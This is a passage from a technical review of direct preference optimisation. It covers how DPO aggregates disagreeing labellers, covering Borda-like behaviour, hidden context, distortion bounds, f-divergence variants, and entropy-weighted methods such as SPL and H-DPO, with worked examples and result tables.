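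The third premise is therefore too simple. DPO at a small β concentrates on one answer, but that answer can be the minority's favourite. B, the first choice of 40% and the second choice of the rest, wins here because everybody finds it tolerable. Halpern and colleagues describe this as Borda's characteristic strength, and also report the standard objection that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

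The outcome also depends on how many versions of each answer are in the data. If three paraphrases of A are added and people are indifferent between them and the original, A's count becomes 54% and B's 52%, so A is ahead again. This problem is realistic because answers sampled from a language model tend to be variations on a few themes. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that Bradley–Terry training is not robust to such near-duplicates, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. The remedy requires a measure of how similar two answers are, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

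Labellers can influence a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite would win.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeller's identity and mood, facts that only the labeller knows, and the instructions for making the comparison.

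Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

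Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of users and annoys the other 80%, who each lose one point. Including it raises average welfare by 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons. DPO counts each comparison equally, however much the person making it stands to gain or lose. If the reference model includes the information half the time and β = 0.1, the DPO optimum leaves it out about a million times as often as it includes it.

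Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context shifts people's utilities independently and in the same way for every answer, the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because income affects the value of one answer far more than that of the other. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

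"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" finds that hidden context has an effect in a real dataset, HH-RLHF. Some of the dataset's labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset isn't given the criterion behind each choice. The paper tests reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counts how often the harmful answer scores higher than a safe one.

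| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that the harmlessness labellers would presumably reject. The experiment measured scores but didn't train a chatbot on them, so the 25.1% isn't the rate at which a finished model would give harmful answers.

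### How much average welfare can be lost

The Pell Grant example shows that DPO can lower average welfare, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss with a quantity called distortion. It is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of the highest achievable average utility.

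Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry model based on them. A parameter k sets how reliably choices follow utilities. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) They suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

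Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic function flattens out. At k = 4.6, a utility difference of 1 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 99%, while a difference of 0.1 raises it to 61%. A preference ten times as strong therefore has only about four times the effect on the data. In the worst case that Gölz and colleagues build from this, 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Each answer then has an almost exactly 50% chance of beating any other. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the comparisons provide practically no evidence that A is better. When there are many answers, any method that gets one comparison per person will usually fail to identify A.

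Gölz and colleagues compare DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use rewards. Nash learning treats alignment as a game between two policies, both kept within a set distance of the reference model. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, averaged over the population, against those of any other policy within that distance. In the cycle of three groups, with no limit on distance, this policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time.

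| | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and RLHF | At least about k, at most about k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About k/2 | About k/2 |

These are approximations for large k. At k = 4.6, the exact upper bounds on distortion are 2.34 for Nash learning and 5.5 for DPO without a KL limit. With a KL limit, DPO has no such guarantee, and its distortion can be arbitrarily large at any k if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

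The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compare and those that the model can give. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that most people love but the reference model almost never gives. The KL limit prevents the policy from shifting to C, so it has to choose between A and B. Most people like A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority loves B. Both usually lose to C, but the proportions can be set so that B loses slightly less often. B then gets the higher reward, and the policy gives almost everybody an answer they don't value. DPO datasets often contain answers from other models, so such a mismatch is plausible, although the proof uses an extreme one. It is an open question whether DPO does better when the compared answers come from the reference model.

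These bounds all concern the worst case, and the loss could be far smaller for a typical population. They also assume that k is the same for everyone, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the policy can freely adjust the probability of every answer to a prompt.

Nash learning is better for average utility but not necessarily for minorities. In the example with A, B and C, 60% rank A first, so A beats both other answers. Nash learning with no distance limit would then always give A, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 would mostly give B. Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole, and a subgroup can do worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a policy that could vary by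 group.

These results depend little on the choice of divergence. According to Gölz and colleagues, the proof for Nash learning uses only a basic geometric property of the set of allowed policies, so it also covers other ways of limiting the distance from the reference model. The difference between Nash learning and DPO comes from the aggregation rule.

### Whose opinions trained models express

Observations of trained models fit the prediction of collapse. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of demographic groups. Xiao and colleagues cite the study's finding that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. The study predates DPO, so it shows only that the problem existed before the method.

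In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading models. They also identified a cause that arises before any loss function is applied. Developers usually sample the answers for a comparison from a language model, and those answers are so alike that labellers with different values cannot express the difference. If both answers advise saying nothing to the manager, for example, no penalty or aggregation rule can recover the preference for openness. The researchers' dataset, Community Alignment, contains almost 200,000 comparisons between answers that they prompted a model to make different.

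Neither study isolates the effect of DPO, because the models had also gone through pretraining and other stages. The controlled runs by Dierking and colleagues come closer to isolating it. Their result for weaker penalties agrees in direction with the table of β values above, though it comes from entirely one-sided data.

### When the majority should win

A model should not reproduce every disagreement in proportion. If 30% of labellers prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, a distributionally pluralistic model would give the wrong dose 30% of the time. With an even reference model, DPO at β = 0.1 reduces this to about 0.02%. If labellers are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority view among 101 of them is right about 98% of the time. On such questions, the sharpening that looked like collapse is therefore a sensible way to pool evidence.

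When people disagree about a harmful request, some of them want the harmful answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count tends to limit the influence of such people, for the same reason that it fails the students who need the Pell Grant.

This reply supports favouring the better-informed view, but DPO favours that view only when it is also the popular one. If 60% of labellers share a misconception, the calculation for A and B still applies, and the model repeats the misconception 98.3% of the time. The comparisons don't record whether a 60–40 split reflects error, indifference or a conflict of values, and developers normally set a single β for all prompts. If the split and the reference probabilities are the same, a β low enough to suppress a minority's mistakes about medicine also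 suppresses a minority's views on religion.

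## Replacing the reverse KL by another f-divergence

The fourth premise of the complaint is that another divergence would keep the answers that people with minority values prefer. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked out how to change the divergence in DPO's loss and called the result f-DPO. They did this partly because they read the opinion-poll study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues as evidence that RLHF with a reverse KL penalty limits the range of political views a model expresses.

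### A family of penalties

An f-divergence applies a function f to the probability ratio u of each answer and averages the results under the reference model:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = average of f(u) over answers from π_ref, where u = π/π_ref.

The function f must be convex (its slope never decreases as u grows), and f(1) must be 0, so that an answer whose probability hasn't changed (u = 1) adds nothing to the total. Because u averages 1 under the reference model, these conditions ensure that the total is never negative.

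Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, because multiplying log u by u turns an average under the reference model into an average under the policy. The forward KL comes from f(u) = −log u. Wang and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an equal mixture of both, and the α-divergences, which range from the reverse KL at α = 0 to the forward KL at α = 1.

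| Divergence | f(u) | Slope f'(u) | u·f''(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(1 + u) |
| α-divergence | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | u^(−α) |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 1/u |

The slope f'(u) replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward. The last column, explained below, shows how strongly training pushes on an answer.

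### From the penalty to the loss

Fix one prompt. The policy should maximise the average reward minus β times the f-divergence, under two constraints: the probabilities must add up to 1, and none of them may be negative. The standard way to handle constraints is to add a multiplier for each, which gives the Lagrangian

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) + Σ μ(y)·π(y).

The sums run over all possible answers. There is one λ for the whole prompt, but a separate μ(y), never negative, for each answer. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero, so

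r(y) − βf'(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

λ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as β log Z(x) did in standard DPO, but μ(y) would not, and nobody could compute it for every answer.

A rule called complementary slackness removes it. The rule requires μ(y)·π(y) = 0, so μ(y) can differ from zero only for an answer with zero probability. But such an answer would have u = 0, and the equation above would then need the value of f'(0). For all four rows of the table that value doesn't exist, since the slope falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0. Every answer must therefore keep some probability, provided the reference model gives it some, and μ(y) is zero throughout. What remains is

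r(y) = βf'(u(y)) + λ, or equivalently π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the slope function and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss for a pair:

loss = −log σ(βf'(u(y_w)) − βf'(u(y_l))).

With the reverse KL, the inverse is an exponential, which gives standard DPO. With the forward KL, the formula becomes u = β/(λ − r), the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

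The paper first gives a different formula for π*, which omits λ and divides the whole expression by a constant Z(x). That formula works only for the reverse KL. With a forward KL penalty and positive rewards, it would make better answers less likely. The theorem and the loss don't depend on it.

### Two penalties that fail

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) sharpen the condition in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. If f' has a limit as u approaches 0, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, and f doesn't need to be convex. The total penalty for dropping an answer can be finite, as it is for the reverse KL. The derivation still works because restoring a little probability to a dropped answer initially reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite loss of reward.

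The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², fails because the slope of f at zero is only −2. In the earlier 60–40 case with an even reference model, the rewards of A and B differ by 0.405. With β = 0.1, their values of u would have to differ by 0.405/0.2, or 2.03, but these values average 1 and can't be negative, so they can differ by at most 2. The optimal policy therefore gives B a probability of exactly zero, as it would for a majority of 70% or 90%. DPO needs to recover the rewards from the policy, which is impossible when different rewards give the same policy. Adding a reverse KL term to the chi-squared penalty makes the rewards recoverable again.

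For total variation, f(u) = ½|u − 1|, which has a slope of −½ below u = 1 and +½ above it. An implicit reward built on this slope could take only two values, so with β = 0.1 the policy could predict only win rates of 47.5%, 50% or 52.5%. The slope is also constant on either side of the jump, so the loss has zero gradient there and gradient descent cannot update the policy.

### How hard each penalty pushes

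In standard DPO, an answer's implicit reward rises by β for each unit increase in its log-probability. For other divergences, the reward rises at a rate of β·u·f''(u), where u is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. Under the forward KL, this rate is β/u, so it is ten times its starting value for an answer that has become ten times rarer (u = 0.1) and a tenth of its starting value for one that has become ten times more common.

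The implicit reward of a rejected answer therefore falls quickly as the answer becomes rarer, so training can fit a preference with a smaller drop in the answer's probability. Suppose the policy must predict that the chosen answer wins 90% of the time, with β = 0.1, and that only the rejected answer's probability changes. Its log-probability must fall by 22 under the reverse KL, by 5 under an α-divergence with α = 0.5, and by 3.1 under the forward KL. For an answer of 200 tokens, a fall of 3.1 amounts to making each token about 1.6% less likely.

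As a side effect, making the chosen answer more likely under the forward KL adds very little to the margin, because the answer's implicit reward can never rise more than β above its starting value. In the earlier example of two policies with the same DPO loss, the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected answers were 2 and 0.5 under the first policy, and 0.5 and 0.125 under the second. With a forward KL penalty and β = 0.1, the margins are 0.15 and 0.60, so the loss is lower for the second policy, even though both answers have become less likely under it.

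Long answers can also produce extreme values. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% less likely, the implicit reward with β = 0.1 is −2.1 under the reverse KL and about −140 million under the forward KL. A chosen answer that drifts this far would dominate its batch.

### The 60–40 split under each penalty

For the 60–40 split, the condition at the optimum is βf'(u_A) − βf'(u_B) = log 1.5. With an even reference model, u_A and u_B also add up to 2, so the two equations determine both values for each penalty. The last column repeats the calculation for a 90–10 split.

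| Penalty | β | A's share, 60–40 split | B's share, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.1 | 99.4% | under 0.0001% |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 98.3% | under 0.0001% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.2 | 95.3% | 0.0006% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 89.2% | 2.2% |
| Reverse KL | 0.192 | 89.2% | 0.001% |

At β = 0.1, replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL raises the minority's share from 1.7% to 10.8%, which is still far below 40%.

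The Jensen–Shannon rows show that penalties with the same β can differ in strength. Near u = 1, the Jensen–Shannon penalty as Wang and colleagues write it has half the curvature of the others, so it needs twice the β to restrain small changes equally. It is harsher on the minority than the reverse KL at β = 0.1 but milder at β = 0.2. Comparing penalties at a single β therefore mixes the effect of their shape with the effect of their strength.

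A developer who only wanted the forward KL's result for the 60–40 split could keep standard DPO and nearly double β. But the last row shows that the forward KL better protects answers that lose heavily. With a 90–10 split, it leaves the minority's answer at 2.2%, while the adjusted reverse KL leaves it at 0.001%.

The forward KL preserves mistakes in the same way. At β = 0.1, the wrong dose of medicine that 30% of labellers preferred keeps a probability of 5.6%, compared with 0.02% under standard DPO.

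The reference model also keeps its influence, as Xiao and colleagues said it would. For the 60–40 split, the forward KL optimum gives A 78.5% of the time if the reference model gives it 10% of the time, and 98.0% if the reference model gives it 90% of the time. The forward KL is also unsuitable for making the model's answers match the spread of opinion, even at a large β. With β = 1 and a reference model that splits evenly between the answers, the reverse KL reproduces any split exactly. The forward KL turns 60% into 59.8%, but it turns 90% into 82.2%, which over-represents the 10% minority.

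### Every convex penalty picks the same winners

The table changes how much B keeps, but A comes first in every row. This isn't an accident of the numbers. Suppose a share p of the comparisons favours A. At the optimum of f-DPO,

f'(u_A) − f'(u_B) = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

If p is more than half, the right-hand side is positive for every β, so f'(u_A) is greater than f'(u_B). Because f' increases with u, u_A is also greater than u_B. Whichever of these divergences the developer picks, the majority's answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the minority's than it was under the reference model.

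The argument extends to any number of answers. If the policy can adjust each answer's probability freely, the best-fitting differences in reward depend only on the comparisons. The divergence affects only how the formula r = βf'(u) + λ then converts those rewards into probabilities. Because f' is increasing, the conversion can't change their order.

The earlier examples of aggregation therefore have qualitatively the same results under every penalty in the table. The Borda winner still has the highest probability ratio, and the cycle of three groups still leaves the policy identical to the reference model. Training still makes the policy less likely to give the information about the Pell Grant, although the policy would give it more often under a forward KL penalty.

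The proof needs f' to increase everywhere, which a nonconvex f doesn't guarantee. Pipano and colleagues study f(u) = ½(log u)², whose slope, (log u)/u, rises until u reaches about 2.7 and then falls. An answer that has become twenty times as likely therefore has a lower implicit reward than one that has doubled. A higher reward no longer always means a larger increase in probability, but this happens regardless of who preferred which answer, so it doesn't provide a way to represent a minority.

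The survey by Liu and colleagues also classifies the two separately, with changes of divergence under constraint mechanisms and methods for handling disagreement among annotators under data strategy.

The choice of divergence may matter more than the optimum suggests when one answer has won all of its comparisons. No penalty in the table stops the loser's probability from heading to zero, but it falls much faster under some penalties than others. By the time a policy predicts the win with 99.9% confidence, at β = 0.1 and with an even reference model, the loser has about 0.7% left under the forward KL and about 10⁻³⁰ under the reverse KL. Such one-sided pairs are common, so training with a forward KL penalty for a limited number of steps could leave a noticeable probability on many answers that standard DPO would have virtually eliminated.

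The protection applies only to answers that appear in the data. Pipano and colleagues prove that the f-DPO loss can also be derived from a different optimisation problem, whose penalty covers only the answers in the preference pairs. The optimum of that problem can give an answer outside the pairs zero probability. The choice of f therefore does not guarantee that a minority view absent from the pairs keeps any probability.

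### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO in 2023 on models that are small and old by present standards. In the first test, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using the IMDB dataset, with rewards from a sentiment classifier. They compared f-DPO at β = 0.1 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. PPO used the classifier's scores directly during training, yet f-DPO reached a higher reward at the same distance from the reference model. PPO became unstable when the reward included a Jensen–Shannon or forward KL penalty, because these penalties fluctuate much more than the reverse KL. Among the f-DPO models, entropy (the spread of probability over possible outputs) was lowest with the reverse KL and highest with the forward KL.

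The second test used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 answers for each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of these answers overlaps, so a lower value means more variety. The last column gives the proportion of word pairs that are distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
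|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is presumably the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, so guessing would give 50%. As the penalty moves towards the forward KL, variety rises and accuracy mostly falls. The forward KL raises entropy by 6% and brings accuracy close to guessing.

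All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. If so, the standard error is about three percentage points, the reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by a single pair, and the forward KL model's ranking can't be distinguished from chance. Jensen–Shannon's small advantage in variety also disappeared when Wang and colleagues raised or lowered the randomness of sampling. Its answers then overlapped slightly more than those of the reverse KL.

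The third test used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The f-DPO models matched or beat their PPO counterparts. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon version to the reverse KL version, although the reverse KL version had the higher accuracy, and it rated the forward KL version lowest. The answers were generally poor. One of the winning Jensen–Shannon answers explains protein synthesis and then repeats the same sentence about ribosomes over and over.

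Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They prove an upper limit on how much training can increase the average calibration error, which depends on the divergence from the starting model. For KL, the limit is 2√(2·KL). This error can't exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once the KL is above 0.125, and even the reverse KL optimum for the 60–40 split has a KL of 0.61. When they measured calibration, it got worse as training went on, but less so with a larger β.

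### A later comparison

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. All versions started from the same SFT model and used the same β, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset and with the SFT model's answers. The entropy figures are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues.

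| Model | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against SFT model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before preference training | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 |

The trade-off between quality and variety appears again, but the SFT row shows that the forward KL model did hardly better against the dataset's preferred answers than the model it started from. It kept its variety largely by learning little, as one would expect from a penalty that lets training stop after a small change. Stopping standard DPO early or raising its β might have given much the same result, but Kim and colleagues didn't include such a run.

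The results for α = 0.1, which is close to the reverse KL, are better evidence for changing the divergence. This version's win rate against the preferred answers rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 15 for DPO, and it lost only about half as much entropy. But its win rate against the SFT model was 7.5 points lower than DPO's. Kim and colleagues also chose it from four values of α because it had the best win rate, so the comparison slightly favours it.

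Responses from the Jensen–Shannon model were less varied than DPO's and had a somewhat higher win rate against the preferred answers. The arithmetic for the 60–40 split predicts this order at equal β, but the differences are small. The win rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a test on 200 prompts, where the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

Kim and colleagues also tested f-PO, a method with a confusingly similar name that keeps DPO's target π* but changes the divergence used to fit the policy to it. Standard DPO corresponds to using the forward KL for this fit. Replacing it with the reverse KL lowered entropy from 2.801 to 2.321 and barely changed the win rate. The drop in entropy is consistent with statisticians' description of the reverse KL as mode-seeking when the target is fixed. However, this result concerns the fit to the target, not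 the penalty that Das and colleagues want to replace.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Bregman preference optimisation, keeps standard DPO's reverse KL and its optimum but changes how much weight each pair gets during training. Its best version beat DPO on both win rate against the preferred answers (57.0%) and entropy (3.010). Since the two methods share an optimum, the improvement must come from how training proceeds, and models evidently stop well short of the optimum. Applying the same weighting to the forward KL version of f-DPO raised its win rate from 34.5% to 39.5%, still below DPO's, and lowered its entropy slightly.

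There is little evidence from larger models. Pipano and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2026, but the functions they compared with DPO did not include the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

None of these experiments measured whether the trained models agreed better with different groups of people. Their measures of variety all concern probabilities or wording, and can be high even when a model gives only one side's view. For example, a model that always gives the majority's advice about the manager, in a hundred equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 4.6, while a model that gives each side's advice half of the time, in one wording each, has an entropy of 0.69.

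## Penalties designed for variety or against over-optimisation

Changing to another convex f-divergence can leave a losing answer with more probability, but training still moves the policy towards the majority's answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose a penalty that can also move it the other way. They start by writing the reverse KL as the difference between two quantities:

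KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The entropy H(π) measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across answers, and is the average of −log π over the policy's answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the same answers, so it is high when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Standard DPO weights both terms by β, so a developer who lowers β to give preferences more influence also weakens the entropy term, which keeps answers varied.

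Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. Removing the penalty would make the loss worse, so their argument works better as an objection to using one weight for both terms. Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), uses an entropy weight a and a cross-entropy weight b, and maximises

(average of r(y) over answers y from π) + a·H(π) − b·H(π, π_ref).

As in the derivation of f-DPO, the derivative at the optimum must be the same constant λ for every answer:

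r(y) − a(log π(y) + 1) + b log π_ref(y) = λ.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a),

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". Solving for the reward instead, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model, gives the loss for a pair:

loss = −log σ(a log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − b log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))).

Setting a = b = β gives standard DPO. When a and b differ, the implicit reward is b log u + (a − b) log π, up to a constant, so it depends on the answer's probability as well as on how far that probability has moved. In the earlier pair about the manager, standard DPO gave the chosen answer a margin of 0.063, although the policy was still slightly more likely to give the rejected one. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the margin is only 0.005.

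### The 60–40 split with two weights

In the 60–40 case, the odds of A against B at the optimum are 1.5^(1/a) times the reference model's odds raised to the power b/a. The table shows A's share with b fixed at 0.1.

| Entropy weight a | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard DPO) | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 71.7% | 88.4% | 95.8% |
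| 1 | 54.6% | 60.0% | 65.1% |

With a = 1 and an even reference model, the policy gives A 60% of the time. Standard DPO with β = 1 does the same, but it gives A 14.3% of the time when the reference model is lopsided against A and 93.1% when it is lopsided towards A. Separate weights make the result much less dependent on the reference model.

In the last column, B rises from 10% under the reference model to 35%, even though most people prefer A. No convex f-divergence can do this. The split penalty can because it isn't a divergence when the weights differ, as Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) point out in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*. A divergence is smallest when the policy equals the reference model, whereas a penalty with a greater than b is smallest at a more even distribution. If people like two answers equally and the reference model produces them in a ratio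 of nine to one, the optimal policy with a = 1 and b = 0.1 produces them in a ratio of about 1.25 to one.

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to any number of answers. With a = 1 and an even reference model, the policy gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. But their proof assumes that one reward function fits everybody's preferences, and the earlier example breaks that assumption: 60% of people ranked A first, 40% ranked B first and nobody ranked C first. The entropy weight preserves the proportions in the fitted rewards, which follow the Borda counts and can differ from the proportions in the population. In this example, SPL would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

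Proportional representation also applies to labellers' mistakes. If 30% of labellers preferred the wrong dose of a medicine, the model would give that dose in 30% of its answers to the question. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be noisy, and found that SPL worked best with an entropy weight between standard DPO's and 1.

### A temperature for whole answers

SPL's optimum is standard DPO's optimum at β = b, raised to the power b/a and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore call a/b a global temperature. At a global temperature of 2, the probability of each complete answer is proportional to the square root of its probability under standard DPO, which brings the probabilities of common and rare answers closer together.

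Ordinary sampling temperature works on one token at a time. The developer raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, rescales, draws a token and repeats. The results can differ considerably from those of applying temperature to whole responses. Suppose a model advises telling the manager 60% of the time, always in the same words, and advises waiting 40% of the time, in four wordings with a 10% probability each. The first token shows which advice will follow.

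| | Advises telling | Advises waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 60% | 40% |
| Token temperature of 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Global temperature of 2 | 38% | 62% |

A global temperature never changes the order of individual answers, which Slocum and colleagues count as an advantage over token temperature. In the example, the most likely answer is still to tell the manager. But the order of the two views has reversed, because flattening the distribution raises the total probability of the view with more wordings. The guarantee of a 60–40 split also applies only to individual answers, so a developer who wanted views to be represented proportionally would have to group the wordings first.

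Slocum and colleagues found that SPL's text stayed readable at high global temperatures, while DPO's broke down at token temperatures not far above 1. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO reused the same doctor's name. At a token temperature of 1.4, DPO produced many strings that weren't words, whereas SPL at a global temperature of 2 varied the stories with much less damage to the text.

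The formula for the optimum doesn't explain this result. For example, ten suitable tokens might share 99% of the probability at every step, while 30,000 unsuitable ones share the other 1%. If each token is independent of the rest, the two kinds of temperature are identical, and a temperature of 2 raises the unsuitable tokens' share to 85%. Over a long answer, no realistic difference in reward could offset that. SPL models' answers probably remain readable because training stops far from the optimum and the loss covers only answers in the preference pairs, which are nearly all fluent.

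### More variety or sharper output

Omura and colleagues use the same formula for the opposite purpose. Their method, H-DPO, usually sets the entropy weight below the cross-entropy weight, which makes the policy more concentrated than standard DPO would.

The H-DPO paper motivates its method with the example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. It shows that even reverse KL, which is known for favouring one peak, can produce a wide curve that covers both. With peaks 4 apart, the curve covered both until a/b was lowered to 0.6. With peaks 6 apart, the curve fitted only one even under ordinary reverse KL. A language model isn't limited to one peak, so this example is weak support for the method. The paper's practical argument is better. Developers often sample at temperatures below 1 because the answers are more accurate, and H-DPO builds that sharpening into training.

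They trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons made with AI feedback. The cross-entropy weight b was 0.01. The table gives average scores over three runs on school maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval), along with the entropy per token at a sampling temperature of 1.

| a/b | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
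|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

The gains are small, and on GSM8K the standard errors of one to two points are nearly as large as the differences. As a control, Omura and colleagues also tested DPO with β lowered to 0.009, which matches the entropy weight of the third row. It scored lower than ordinary DPO on three of the four tests, so the improvement doesn't come from a weaker penalty alone. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the results were mixed, and the coding score fell from 2.7 to below 1.

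Training a model to have lower entropy does not necessarily make its answers less varied in use. On MMLU-Pro, H-DPO models lost less accuracy as the sampling temperature rose. At the same accuracy, models with a smaller a/b gave more varied answers.

Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with DPO on the same kind of task, using nearly the same starting model and the same preference data, but with b = 0.1. They sampled up to 128 solutions to each maths problem and counted the problem as solved if any solution was right. These are the results for GSM8K problems that were hard or moderately difficult for another model.

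| | Hard, 1 sample | Hard, 128 samples | Medium, 1 sample | Medium, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 85.3% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 6.1% | 80.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 5.8% | 81.1% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 5.2% | 74.4% |

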